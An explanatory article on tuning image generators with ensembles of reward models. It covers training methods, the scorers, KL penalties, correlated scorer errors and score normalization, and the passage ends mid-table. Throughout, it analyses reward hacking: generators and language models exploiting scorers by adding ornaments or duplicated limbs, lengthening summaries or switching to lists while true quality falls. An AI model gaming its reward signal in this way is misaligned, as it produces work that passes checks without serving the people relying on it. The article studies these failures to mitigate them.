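# Reward model ensembles in the tuning of image generators

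## What are the scorers, and what goes wrong when a generator is tuned to one of them?

A reward model ensemble is a group of two or more scoring models whose outputs together train another model. In text-to-image generation, that model is a generator such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, which turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train the generator on a very large set of captioned images, which teaches it what pictures look like but not which ones people prefer. They then tune it to make pictures that get high scores from a scorer. A scorer is a model or rule that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number that stands in for human judgment.

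A generator tuned hard against one scorer tends to drift toward pictures that the scorer overrates, and its pictures tend to become more alike. Many developers therefore tune against several scorers at once. This could reduce the first problem without reducing the second, since a combined score could be harder to exploit and still reward a single kind of picture.

### How a score enters training

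A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise from an array of random numbers. At each step, a neural network that also reads the prompt estimates the noise in the array, and the sampler removes part of it. This often takes a few dozen steps. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) writes the intermediate states as xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where x₀ is the finished image, ε is Gaussian noise, and the share of noise σₜ shrinks as sampling proceeds. Flow models also go from noise to image, but their network learns the direction of travel along the path. In both kinds of model, the random starting array, fixed by a number called the seed, determines which of many possible pictures the prompt produces.

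Developers can use a score to tune an image generator in three ways, the most direct of which uses gradients. Most scorers are neural networks, so a developer can compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and use this to update the generator's weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), in *ImageReward*. They found that with 40 denoising steps, scores are almost no guide to final quality during the first 15 steps and generally separate good pictures from bad after step 30. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, has the generator predict the finished picture in one jump, scores that prediction, and sends the gradient back through that single step.

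*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents DRaFT, which runs the sampling to its end and sends the gradient back through only the last K steps. Sending it back further gave worse results, probably because gradients explode over long chains. On a benchmark scored by HPSv2, one of the preference models described below, the untuned generator averaged 0.270. Tuning through all 50 steps raised the average to 0.303, and tuning through the last step alone raised it to 0.347.

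Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the scorer. DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization) treats every denoising step as an action, gives a reward only for the finished picture, and makes the steps that led to high rewards more probable. This works with any score, including the output of a program that checks the spelling on a sign in the picture. But it is slower. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the score of one aesthetic model more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

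Recent work mostly builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates each image against others generated for the same prompt. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the rating, called the advantage, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. When all the images in a group score almost the same, dividing by the spread of their scores turns tiny differences into full-sized training signals, whether or not those differences reflect anything a person would notice.

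The remaining route turns scores into preference pairs, for use with direct preference optimization (DPO). Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, generate N pictures for a prompt, split them into N/2 pairs, and have their scorer pick a winner and a loser in each. They then keep the winner with the highest individual score and the loser with the lowest. For each of the two images, let Δ be the tuned model's squared error in predicting added noise, minus the same error for the reference model, meaning the generator before tuning. The loss is

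−log σ(−c · (Δ_winner − Δ_loser)),

where σ is the logistic function and c sets the strength. Training lowers the loss by making the model better at reconstructing the winner, relative to the reference, than at reconstructing the loser. The scorer acts only when it selects the pairs. Its mistakes still get in, because a wrongly ranked pair teaches the wrong lesson, but the generator cannot follow the scorer's gradient pixel by pixel.

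### The scorers and their training data

Most work on this subject uses one or more of seven scorers. Several are built on CLIP, a text encoder and an image encoder trained together to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIPScore measures how similar the embeddings of the image and the prompt are. LAION-Aesthetics adds a small network to CLIP's image encoder and does not use the prompt.

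Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two results. HPSv2 relies on recruited annotators instead. For a later version, v2.1, the project page *HPS v2* (2023) mentions only "higher quality datasets". The newest model in that line, HPSv3, replaces CLIP with a language model that accepts images (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *HPSv3*).

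| Scorer | Backbone | Training data | What it was asked to judge | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | CLIP-L image encoder plus a small network | Images with human ratings, from several sources | Beauty, from 1 to 10, without the prompt | Clark and colleagues |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | Captioned images, no preference votes | Match between image and prompt | Eyring and colleagues |
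| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | About 584,000 choices by web-app users | Which of two images the prompt's own writer prefers | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 / v2.1 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | About 798,000 choices by annotators for v2; newer data for v2.1 | Overall preference, with the prompt taken into account | Clark and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.5 million pairs, including photographs and recent generators | Beauty, match to the prompt, coherence | Ma and colleagues |
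| ImageReward | BLIP | About 137,000 expert comparisons | Overall ranking, after ratings for match, fidelity and harmlessness | Xu and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 236,000 image and video samples | Pair rankings and single scores, for generated media and for answers about media | Wang and colleagues |

Several of these seven scorers share a backbone or training data. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned from CLIP ViT-H/14, and LAION-Aesthetics and CLIPScore also use CLIP. HPSv3's training set includes 250,000 pairs from HPSv2's data, 350,000 from PickScore's and 120,000 from ImageReward's. ImageReward and HPSv2 both use prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts. A shared backbone makes two scorers more likely to miss the same defect, but they can still favor different images. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, push color and brightness in opposite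 directions.

PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS models learn from human comparisons by nearly the same rule. The scorer gives two images scores r₁ and r₂, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂). Training adjusts the scorer until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Ma and colleagues show that the losses in the earlier papers reduce to this one. HPSv3 modifies it by predicting a mean and a spread for each score, so that pairs on which annotators were inconsistent affect training less. The rule uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of such a scorer is arbitrary, and a score of 0.3 from one model cannot be compared with 0.3 from another.

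PickScore correctly predicts 70.5% of held-out user choices from its own web app. The scoring gives half credit when either the prediction or the user's choice is a tie, but not both. Human experts who saw the same pairs reached 68.0%, and random guessing 56.8%. The experts did not know what the users had in mind, so PickScore's lead over them is better evidence that the choices are personal than that PickScore judges images better than people do.

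Scorers are also less accurate on test sets other than their own. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, HPSv2 is right on 83.3% of pairs from its own test set, but on only 63.8% of PickScore's and 65.3% of HPSv3's. Plain CLIP gets 48.6% on HPSv3's test set, slightly below chance, even though annotators largely agreed on those pairs.

A typical scorer misjudges roughly a third of the pairs outside its own data, even before anyone tunes a generator against it. Some of the errors are systematic. Ma and colleagues found that the open-source LAION-style aesthetic model is strongly biased toward oil paintings. Clark and colleagues had earlier found the same bias when they searched for the prompt wording that most raised the aesthetic score. The highest-scoring wording described an oil painting with cinematic lighting at golden hour.

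### Reward hacking, diversity collapse and the common look

*Reward hacking* means that the training score rises while the quality people care about falls. He and colleagues, for example, used the output of a text-recognition program as the reward and asked for a storefront with the word "GARDO" on it. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, raised the recognition score but produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds, because the program measured only whether the letters were legible.

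Learned scorers fail less crudely. When Ma and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO against HPSv2, the images filled with meaningless accessories, objects absent from the prompt, and decorative spots of light. They saw much less of this with HPSv3, but HPSv3 is their own scorer, and they based the comparison on sample images.

He and colleagues also state a formal criterion. A training score is hackable, relative to a reference model, if some generator that maximizes the score does worse on the true reward than the reference does. This is stricter than everyday usage. Suppose tuning improves a generator for a thousand steps and then undoes half of the gain. Most people would call the second phase reward hacking, but the final model still beats the reference, so the run alone would not meet the formal criterion. The everyday sense is more useful for reading experiments because it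 focuses on the point where the score and the quality diverge.

In *diversity collapse*, the tuned model's images for one prompt become nearly alike across seeds. Clark and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 2023, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, which later models have long surpassed. They tuned it to maximize the LAION-Aesthetics score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but with further training the model produced very similar high-scoring images, whatever the starting noise.

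The group tried two fixes, and both failed. They randomly switched off parts of the scorer during training, at rates as high as 95%, but the collapse still occurred. They also added a bonus for dissimilarity between images in the same training batch. With a large weight, the bonus increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and led to overly stylized pictures.

Clark and colleagues called the collapse itself "reward hacking", and many later papers use the term as loosely, but the two problems are better kept separate. A generator can collapse without any single picture losing quality, for example by producing the same excellent photograph every time the prompt is "dog". It can also hack its scorer without collapsing, for example by raising its score with different pointless ornaments on a hundred different dogs. A remedy for one problem may not fix the other, and an experiment that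 measures only one cannot show whether both are solved.

A *common look* is a style of lighting, color, polish or faces that recurs across prompts, or across differently tuned models. Clark and colleagues also saw this when they tuned a model to HPSv2 on the 45 animal prompts alone. The model applied the style it had learned there to quite different subjects. They counted this as successful generalization, which is fair if the user wants that style, but it is less welcome when the prompt asks for something else. A larger model of theirs, tuned to a weighted sum of three scorers, sometimes drew richly detailed pictures when the prompt called for a simple drawing. Images with a common look can still vary a lot within each prompt. For example, the dogs may differ in breed, pose and setting but all stand in the same golden light.

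The usual measure of diversity addresses only the variation within a prompt. An experimenter generates n images for one prompt from n seeds and passes each through an image encoder such as CLIP, which returns a list of numbers, the embedding eᵢ. The diversity is the average of

1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of images, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. This is the mean pairwise cosine distance. It is zero when all embeddings point the same way and grows as they spread out, and averaging it over many prompts gives one figure for the generator.

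That figure depends on the encoder, which may respond far more strongly to a change of subject than to a change of brushwork. Noise and artifacts can raise it, so a broken generator may look diverse. It also doesn't count distinct pictures. If eight images fall into two tight clusters of four, 16 of the 28 pairs have one image from each cluster, and the average comes to 57% of the distance between the clusters, although the model has produced only two kinds of picture. And because the figure never compares images made for different prompts, it cannot detect a look they share.

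### The KL penalty and what β does

The standard defense against these failures is to charge the generator for moving away from the reference model. Write p for the distribution of images that the tuned model produces for a prompt, p_ref for that of the reference model, and r(x) for the score of image x. Training then maximizes

J(p) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where E is the average over the tuned model's images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as p puts weight on images that the reference model would rarely make. In practice the penalty is easy to compute. Clark and colleagues used the squared difference between the noise predictions of the two models.

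The best possible p has a closed form:

p∗(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute p∗ into the objective, which becomes J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p∗). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when p equals p∗. The ideal tuned model is therefore the old model reweighted, with each image's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score.

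β sets the exchange rate between score and familiarity. Take two images that the reference model is equally likely to produce, one scoring a single point higher. At β = 1 the tuned model should make the better-scoring one about 2.7 times as often. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. As β grows very large the tuned model returns to the reference, and as it approaches zero nearly all the probability gathers on the top-scoring images, which is diversity collapse by design.

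He et al. reproduced both failures in a toy problem, where a small network had to find several clusters of high reward. With a large β, DDPO stayed so close to its starting point that the reward failed to rise, while a small β made it collapse and miss some clusters.

The formula also shows what the penalty cannot do. For any two images x and y,

p∗(x)/p∗(y) = [p_ref(x)/p_ref(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

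If the scorer wrongly puts x above y, the tuned model will favor x. A larger β reduces this error but doesn't remove it, and it also weakens the effect of every correct judgment. The penalty holds back real improvements too, because an excellent image that the reference model almost never makes stays rare unless its score is high enough to compensate. He and colleagues add that the penalty slows learning as the tuned model moves away from a fixed reference.

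Developers can limit tuning in a similar way by stopping training early, or by scaling down the weight changes afterward so that the model falls between its original and tuned versions. Clark and colleagues compared both methods with a KL penalty on models tuned to HPSv2, using PickScore, which played no part in the training, as a held-out scorer. Scaling down the weight changes kept the best balance between the two scores. The two scorers share a backbone, so the check was not fully independent. None of the three methods uses information about which high scores are mistaken.

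## Why should several scorers be harder to exploit than one?

A second scorer can supply some of the information that the first one lacks. Suppose PickScore greatly overrates a picture and ImageReward does not. Once both scores are on the same scale, their average is less wrong than PickScore's score alone, so a generator gains less by making more pictures like it. The benefit depends on the two scorers making different mistakes.

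### Independent and shared error

Write the score that scorer k gives to image x as

rₖ(x) = q(x) + eₖ(x),

where q is the image's true quality and eₖ is the scorer's error. Assume that each error averages zero over the images made for a prompt. This costs little, because a scorer that overrates all of them by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Let every error have variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two scorers.

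The average of K scores equals q plus the average error. The variance of that average error has K terms of size s², one for each scorer, and K(K − 1) terms of size ρs², one for each ordered pair, all divided by K²:

Var(average error) = [Ks² + K(K − 1)ρs²] / K² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Averaging ten scorers cuts the error variance to a tenth if ρ = 0 and doesn't reduce it at all if ρ = 1. For values in between, each error can be split into two parts. The shared error is the same for all scorers and has variance ρs². The private error is independent from scorer to scorer and has variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging shrinks the private errors but not the shared one, so the variance can't fall below ρs², however many scorers are used.

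The same formula gives the number of independent scorers that would do as well as the ensemble:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

This effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.8 the limit is 1.25, so a thousand such scorers are worth less than two independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind for any set of related information sources and called them "remarkably low".

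Language models used as judges fall near the low end. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. However, they measured error against another learned judge, and independent noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all four models, so the true number may be higher.

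The formula also assumes equally good scorers. Averaging a scorer of error variance 1 with an independent one of variance 4 gives a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better scorer alone. Similarly, on one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, while the majority vote of all nine was right 77.7% of the time.

Scorers can agree even when they share a large error. Afrin and Shihab show this by adding an arbitrary function h(x) to the true quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. If every scorer favors golden light, for example, we can't tell from the scores whether golden light makes pictures better or the scorers share a bias. That requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as fresh human judgments. The spread between scores reflects only the errors that scorers don't share, so a reward that subtracts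 a penalty for disagreement doesn't correct for the shared ones.

### Picking the best of 100 images

Suppose a generator makes 100 images for a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest average score. Assume each scorer's error is independent of image quality, and that both are normally distributed with variance 1. A single such scorer ranks a random pair of images correctly 75% of the time, which is somewhat better than real scorers do outside their own data.

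If v is the variance of the average error, the average score has variance 1 + v. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The winner's score is therefore about 2.51 · √(1 + v) above average. Quality and error contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances:

quality = 2.51 / √(1 + v), error = 2.51 · v / √(1 + v).

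| Scorers | Error variance v | True quality of the winner | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Four, ρ = 0 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| Four, ρ = 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.84 | 1.57 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 1.50 |

A perfect scorer would reach 2.51. Four independent scorers close most of the gap between a single scorer and a perfect one, while four scorers with strongly correlated errors improve the winner by only 0.07.

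Averaging also changes which errors affect the selection. At ρ = 0.8, the single scorer's 1.77 points of error are 1.42 shared and 0.35 private. With four scorers, the private part drops to 0.09, but the shared part rises slightly, to 1.47. Because there is less private noise, the selection depends more on what the scorers have in common, including their shared mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab tested real selection on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Averaging five judges instead of using one raised the share of correct picks by about 3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The gain is small, and it comes from a weak generator that solved only 3% of the problems.

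### Why training is harsher than selection

Choosing among finished images is a mild form of optimization, because the generator does not change. Doubling the candidates from 100 to 200 raises the expected maximum score only from 2.51 to 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the best of 100 images produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the reference model, the quantity used in the KL penalty, is at most ln 100 − 99/100, or about 3.6.

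In the example, harder selection also never lowers quality, because quality and error rise together in a fixed proportion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this proportion and points out that true quality would keep rising with the score if well-behaved independent noise were a scorer's only fault. In the paper's experiments on language models, quality rose and then fell, which noise of that kind cannot explain. The experiments measured quality with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment.

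The main explanation given for why a scorer can be exploited is that it fails outside its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, a scorer learns to reward length and keeps doing so past the point where it helps. An image scorer could learn to treat fine detail or strong contrast the same way.

Reinforcement learning reaches such regions because each update starts from the model the last one produced. In experiments by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, the divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gradient methods such as DRaFT have a further advantage over selection because they can compute which change to an image raises the average score fastest.

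The correlation ρ between scorers' errors depends on the images being scored. On ordinary pictures, two scorers may err for unrelated reasons. Far from their training data, both may extend the same trend in the same direction, making their errors correlated. The correlation measured on the reference model's images can therefore be much lower than the correlation on images from late in training. Afrin and Shihab prove limits on how far best-of-n selection can inflate a score. They extend these limits to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each reaction. They say that full training can break this condition.

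An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) fits this account. A language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with the judgments of several evaluator models as its reward. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run while the reward kept rising, as it had with one.

### What happened when only the random seeds differed

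Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the source of an ensemble's diversity matters. They pretrained five copies of T5, a family of language models, from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *finetune ensemble* combines five reward models that share one pretrained copy, while a *pretrain ensemble* combines five that each come from a different copy.

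The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source. The 25 models scored about the same on held-out data. On the Reddit task, at the largest size of 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The models differed more clearly when one of them was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. It gave its picks an average reward of 2.88, while reward models built from the same pretrained copy gave them 2.63 and models built from other copies gave them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared more of their errors, even though all the models had learned from the same preference data.

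The ensembles performed accordingly. The table shows results for the Reddit task, with a larger T5 reward model as the evaluator and the plain average as the combined reward. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one from the starting model, which had been trained on example summaries but not yet with a reward model. The last two columns show the evaluator's reward after reinforcement learning with two values of β, the weight on the KL penalty.

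| Reward used | Win rate, best of 64 (3B models) | Reward after RL, β = 0.03 (770M models) | Reward after RL, β = 0.01 (770M models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Loosening the penalty (β) from 0.03 to 0.01 made the results worse for the single model and the finetune ensemble, which is reward hacking in the usual sense. The pretrain ensemble improved further, although with the smallest models it also got worse. With 3B models and β = 0.01, it only matched the finetune ensemble at about 2.36, while the single model scored 1.73.

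The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models under test, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the output with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on this data. The ensembles' output did better in this evaluation too, but it revealed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluation had.

Some hacks persisted with every ensemble. Reddit summaries were twice as long after training against the pretrain ensemble, and they copied much longer passages from the post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, since a summary that makes few claims is rarely wrong. Each ensemble member pushed the generator in the same direction when used alone.

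In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. This happened with three of the five members and with the ensemble's average. An average can therefore be exploited when enough members share an error, even if not all of them do.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are good near the boundary between good and bad outputs but too low far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate alike. They also found that the members agreed less and less on how to rank the generator's outputs as training went on. These findings are compatible because, for example, once every summary is too long, length no longer affects the ranking, which then depends on other features that the models score differently.

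### What carries over to image scorers

The members of these ensembles had the same architecture, purpose and preference data. Image scorers usually differ in all three, so their errors could overlap much less, though how much less depends on the particular scorers.

Scorers that share a backbone are the closest parallel to the finetune ensembles. PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, and according to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), HPSv2's training changed only the last 20 layers of CLIP's image encoder and the last 11 of its text encoder. If the frozen earlier layers discard some detail of an image, training on more preference data can't recover it. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem with language models in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They built an ensemble by attaching several small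 trainable modules to one base model, but it estimated uncertainty poorly. They attributed this to the members being too alike, so they added a term to the training loss that makes the modules differ more.

Scorers built on different backbones differ in ways that preference training does not easily erase. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares language reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Image backbones may not leave equally lasting biases, but the result favors mixing backbones over adding another scorer built on the same one.

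Training the scorers on separate preference data also helps, unless one scorer has influenced another's data. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose the photographs for HPSv3's training set, keeping the top 10% in each category. The selection therefore favored photographs that the predictor scored highly, before any annotator voted.

Scorers with different purposes help by covering more of what matters, rather than by canceling noise. Suppose true quality is beauty plus match to the prompt, and one scorer measures only beauty while the other measures only match. Each alone is a poor measure of quality, but their sum is exactly right. An ensemble of near-identical reward models cannot provide this gain.

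A combination of scorers can still miss some flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned four versions of the image generator Janus-Pro. One used an HPS model, one used an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt, one used a language model that judges how well the image matches the prompt, and one used the HPS model and the detector together. All four versions produced warped objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

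Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean picture with one that had such a defect. The HPS model scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs and the LAION-style aesthetic model in 42%. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, at 68% accuracy, counting ties as half. These models differ greatly in design and purpose, but when a picture gains an extra arm and no score drops, they all overrate it by the same amount. This is the shared error in the formula, which averaging does not reduce.

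## How are scores with different scales and conflicting aims combined?

Averaging scores makes sense only if they share a scale, and image scorers use different scales. For pictures from the fast Turbo version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 22.7 from PickScore, 6.3 from the LAION-style aesthetic model, 1.15 from ImageReward and 0.29 from HPS.

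The scorers also measure different things. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, describes an image system tuned with GRPO using one scorer for beauty and another for how well the image matches the prompt. An image can become more beautiful while matching the prompt less closely. Any method of combining the two scores therefore sets a trade-off between beauty and accuracy, whether or not that trade-off is stated.

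### Scale and spread

In a sum, a score's influence depends on its spread rather than its level, because adding 22 points to every picture leaves their order unchanged. (The level would matter if the reward were the lowest of the raw scores, since that would nearly always be the HPS score.) Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of three prompts partway through a training run and measured how much each score varied within a prompt. The standard deviation was between 0.0005 and 0.0009 for HP, a model of human preference, and between 0.06 and 0.09 for ICT, which measures how much of the prompt's content an image contains. In an unweighted sum, a typical difference in ICT would be 100 to 150 times as large as a typical difference in HP.

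Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt, with these invented scores:

| Image | PickScore | HPSv2 | Raw sum | Standardized sum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.0 | 0.270 | **23.270** | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| B | 22.2 | 0.300 | 22.500 | **0.59** | 2.5 |
| C | 22.9 | 0.274 | 23.174 | 0.44 | **2.0** |
| D | 22.3 | 0.272 | 22.572 | −1.42 | 3.0 |

Image A has the highest raw sum, because the PickScores differ by up to 0.8 and the HPSv2 scores by at most 0.03. Standardizing subtracts each scorer's mean over the four images and divides by its standard deviation. B then has the highest sum, because its HPSv2 score is 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, which more than makes up for its PickScore, the lowest of the four. C has the best average rank, because it comes second on both scores and ranks don't reflect the size of a lead.

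None of these rules is right in general. Ranking discards the size of B's lead, which loses useful information if B really is a much better picture but limits the error if HPSv2 has overrated it. One ensemble of nine scorers combines them by average rank.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, present a compromise called CaPO. It replaces each raw score with the image's expected win rate against the other N − 1 images for the same prompt:

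calibrated score of xᵢ = average over all j ≠ i of σ(r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)),

where σ is the logistic function and N is 16 in their experiments. Small leads count roughly in proportion to their size, but large ones level off. A lead of one point gives a win rate of 73%, and a lead of five points gives 99%, so a wildly inflated score earns little more than a clearly good one. The conversion assumes that a point means the same thing for every scorer. That holds only for scorers trained on pairwise choices with this rule, and two of the three scorers in the CaPO experiments were not, so the group had to adjust them first.

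All of these methods compare images made for the same prompt. TextNorm instead rescales an image's score by comparing it with the scores the same image gets for contrasting prompts.

### Normalizing each score or only the sum

GRPO already standardizes rewards within each group of images for a prompt, which might seem to solve the problem of scale. Whether it does depends on the order of operations. Let rₖ,ᵢ be scorer k's score for image i, wₖ its chosen weight, sₖ its standard deviation within the group, and zₖ,ᵢ the standardized score. The usual method adds the raw scores into a total Rᵢ = Σₖ wₖrₖ,ᵢ, whose standard deviation is s_R, and then standardizes the total, so the advantage is

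Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / s_R = Σₖ (wₖsₖ / s_R) · zₖ,ᵢ.

Each scorer's real weight is thus wₖsₖ, its chosen weight times its spread. In the four-image example, PickScore counts 29 times as much as HPSv2 even though both have a chosen weight of 1. Standardizing each score first gives

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖzₖ,ᵢ,

and the chosen weights are then the real ones.

Two groups arrived at this change separately. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which deals with image generation, divides the result by the number of scorers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which deals with language models, rescales the advantages once more over the whole batch of prompts. This keeps their size stable when a developer adds scorers, and without it training sometimes failed to converge.

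Liu and colleagues also point out that standardizing the total of several rewards loses information. In a simple example, two answers are each scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, standardizing them gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now satisfies both criteria. Standardizing each reward before adding them up gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

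Another of the paper's examples does not work. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1. Normalizing the total gives no training signal, and the paper states that normalizing each reward separately would give one. The separate advantages are nonzero, but they are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

Image scorers rarely produce exact ties in the total, but the same effect applies to them. If c is the correlation between two scores within a group, the sum of the two standardized scores has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2c). That is 2 when the scorers agree perfectly, 1.41 when their scores are uncorrelated, and zero when they are exact opposites. In the four-image example, c is −0.66, which gives 0.82. Normalizing the total gives every prompt the same spread of advantages. Separate normalization instead makes the generator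 learn more from prompts on which the scorers agree and less from those on which they disagree, without an explicit penalty. But scorers can also agree because they share an error, and the generator then learns that error faster.

Lyu and colleagues tested their version on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using about 17,600 prompts that ask for text in a given color. The rewards were text accuracy, as measured by a text-recognition program, the probability that a vision-language model assigned to the right color, and PickScore divided by 26. All three had a weight of 1.

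| Model | Color | Accuracy of the writing | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Scores added, then normalized | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Scores normalized, then added | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |

Normalizing the scores before combining them tripled the gain in PickScore, from 0.35 to 1.07, with almost no loss on the other two scores. Dividing PickScore by 26 had squeezed it into a narrow band, so it contributed little to the raw total. In the last row, images also share their early denoising steps and then branch. Branching alone raised PickScore only modestly, so most of the gain seems to come from the normalization. Larger updates are an unlikely explanation, because an average of three standardized scores cannot have a larger spread than a single one. When the group summed the standardized scores instead of averaging them, all three scores rose further, and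 PickScore reached about 23.8.

All of these are training scores. They show that the generator is now optimized for PickScore as well as the other two aims, but not that its pictures are better in any way PickScore does not measure.

Normalizing each scorer's scores separately also has a drawback, because GRPO then magnifies tiny differences in each set of scores. If all the images for a prompt spell the sign correctly and their text-recognition scores differ only by noise, that noise would hardly matter in a raw sum, but it now counts as much as a clear difference in beauty.

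Rewards scaled to the same spread can still differ in how hard they are to raise. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to raise than another, their language models often optimized for the easy one whatever the weights. It worked better to count the easy reward only once the hard one reached a threshold, which is a kind of gate.

Image scorers differ in how readily tuning raises them. When Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to HP alone, its HP score beat the untuned model's on 90% of test images. When they tuned it to CLIPScore alone, its CLIPScore was higher on only 53%. With all four scorers weighted equally, the tuned model had a higher HPS score on 83% of images, but its HP, ICT and CLIPScore results were each higher on only 47% to 52%. Scale is part of the reason. HPS rose by 0.014 when tuned alone and HP by 0.002, so raising HPS added about six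 times as much to the raw sum.

### When one score rises at another's expense

Conflict remains even when every score has the same scale. Ba and colleagues tuned a generator to CLIPScore alone and tracked the other three scores, as percentage changes from the original model:

| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
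| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

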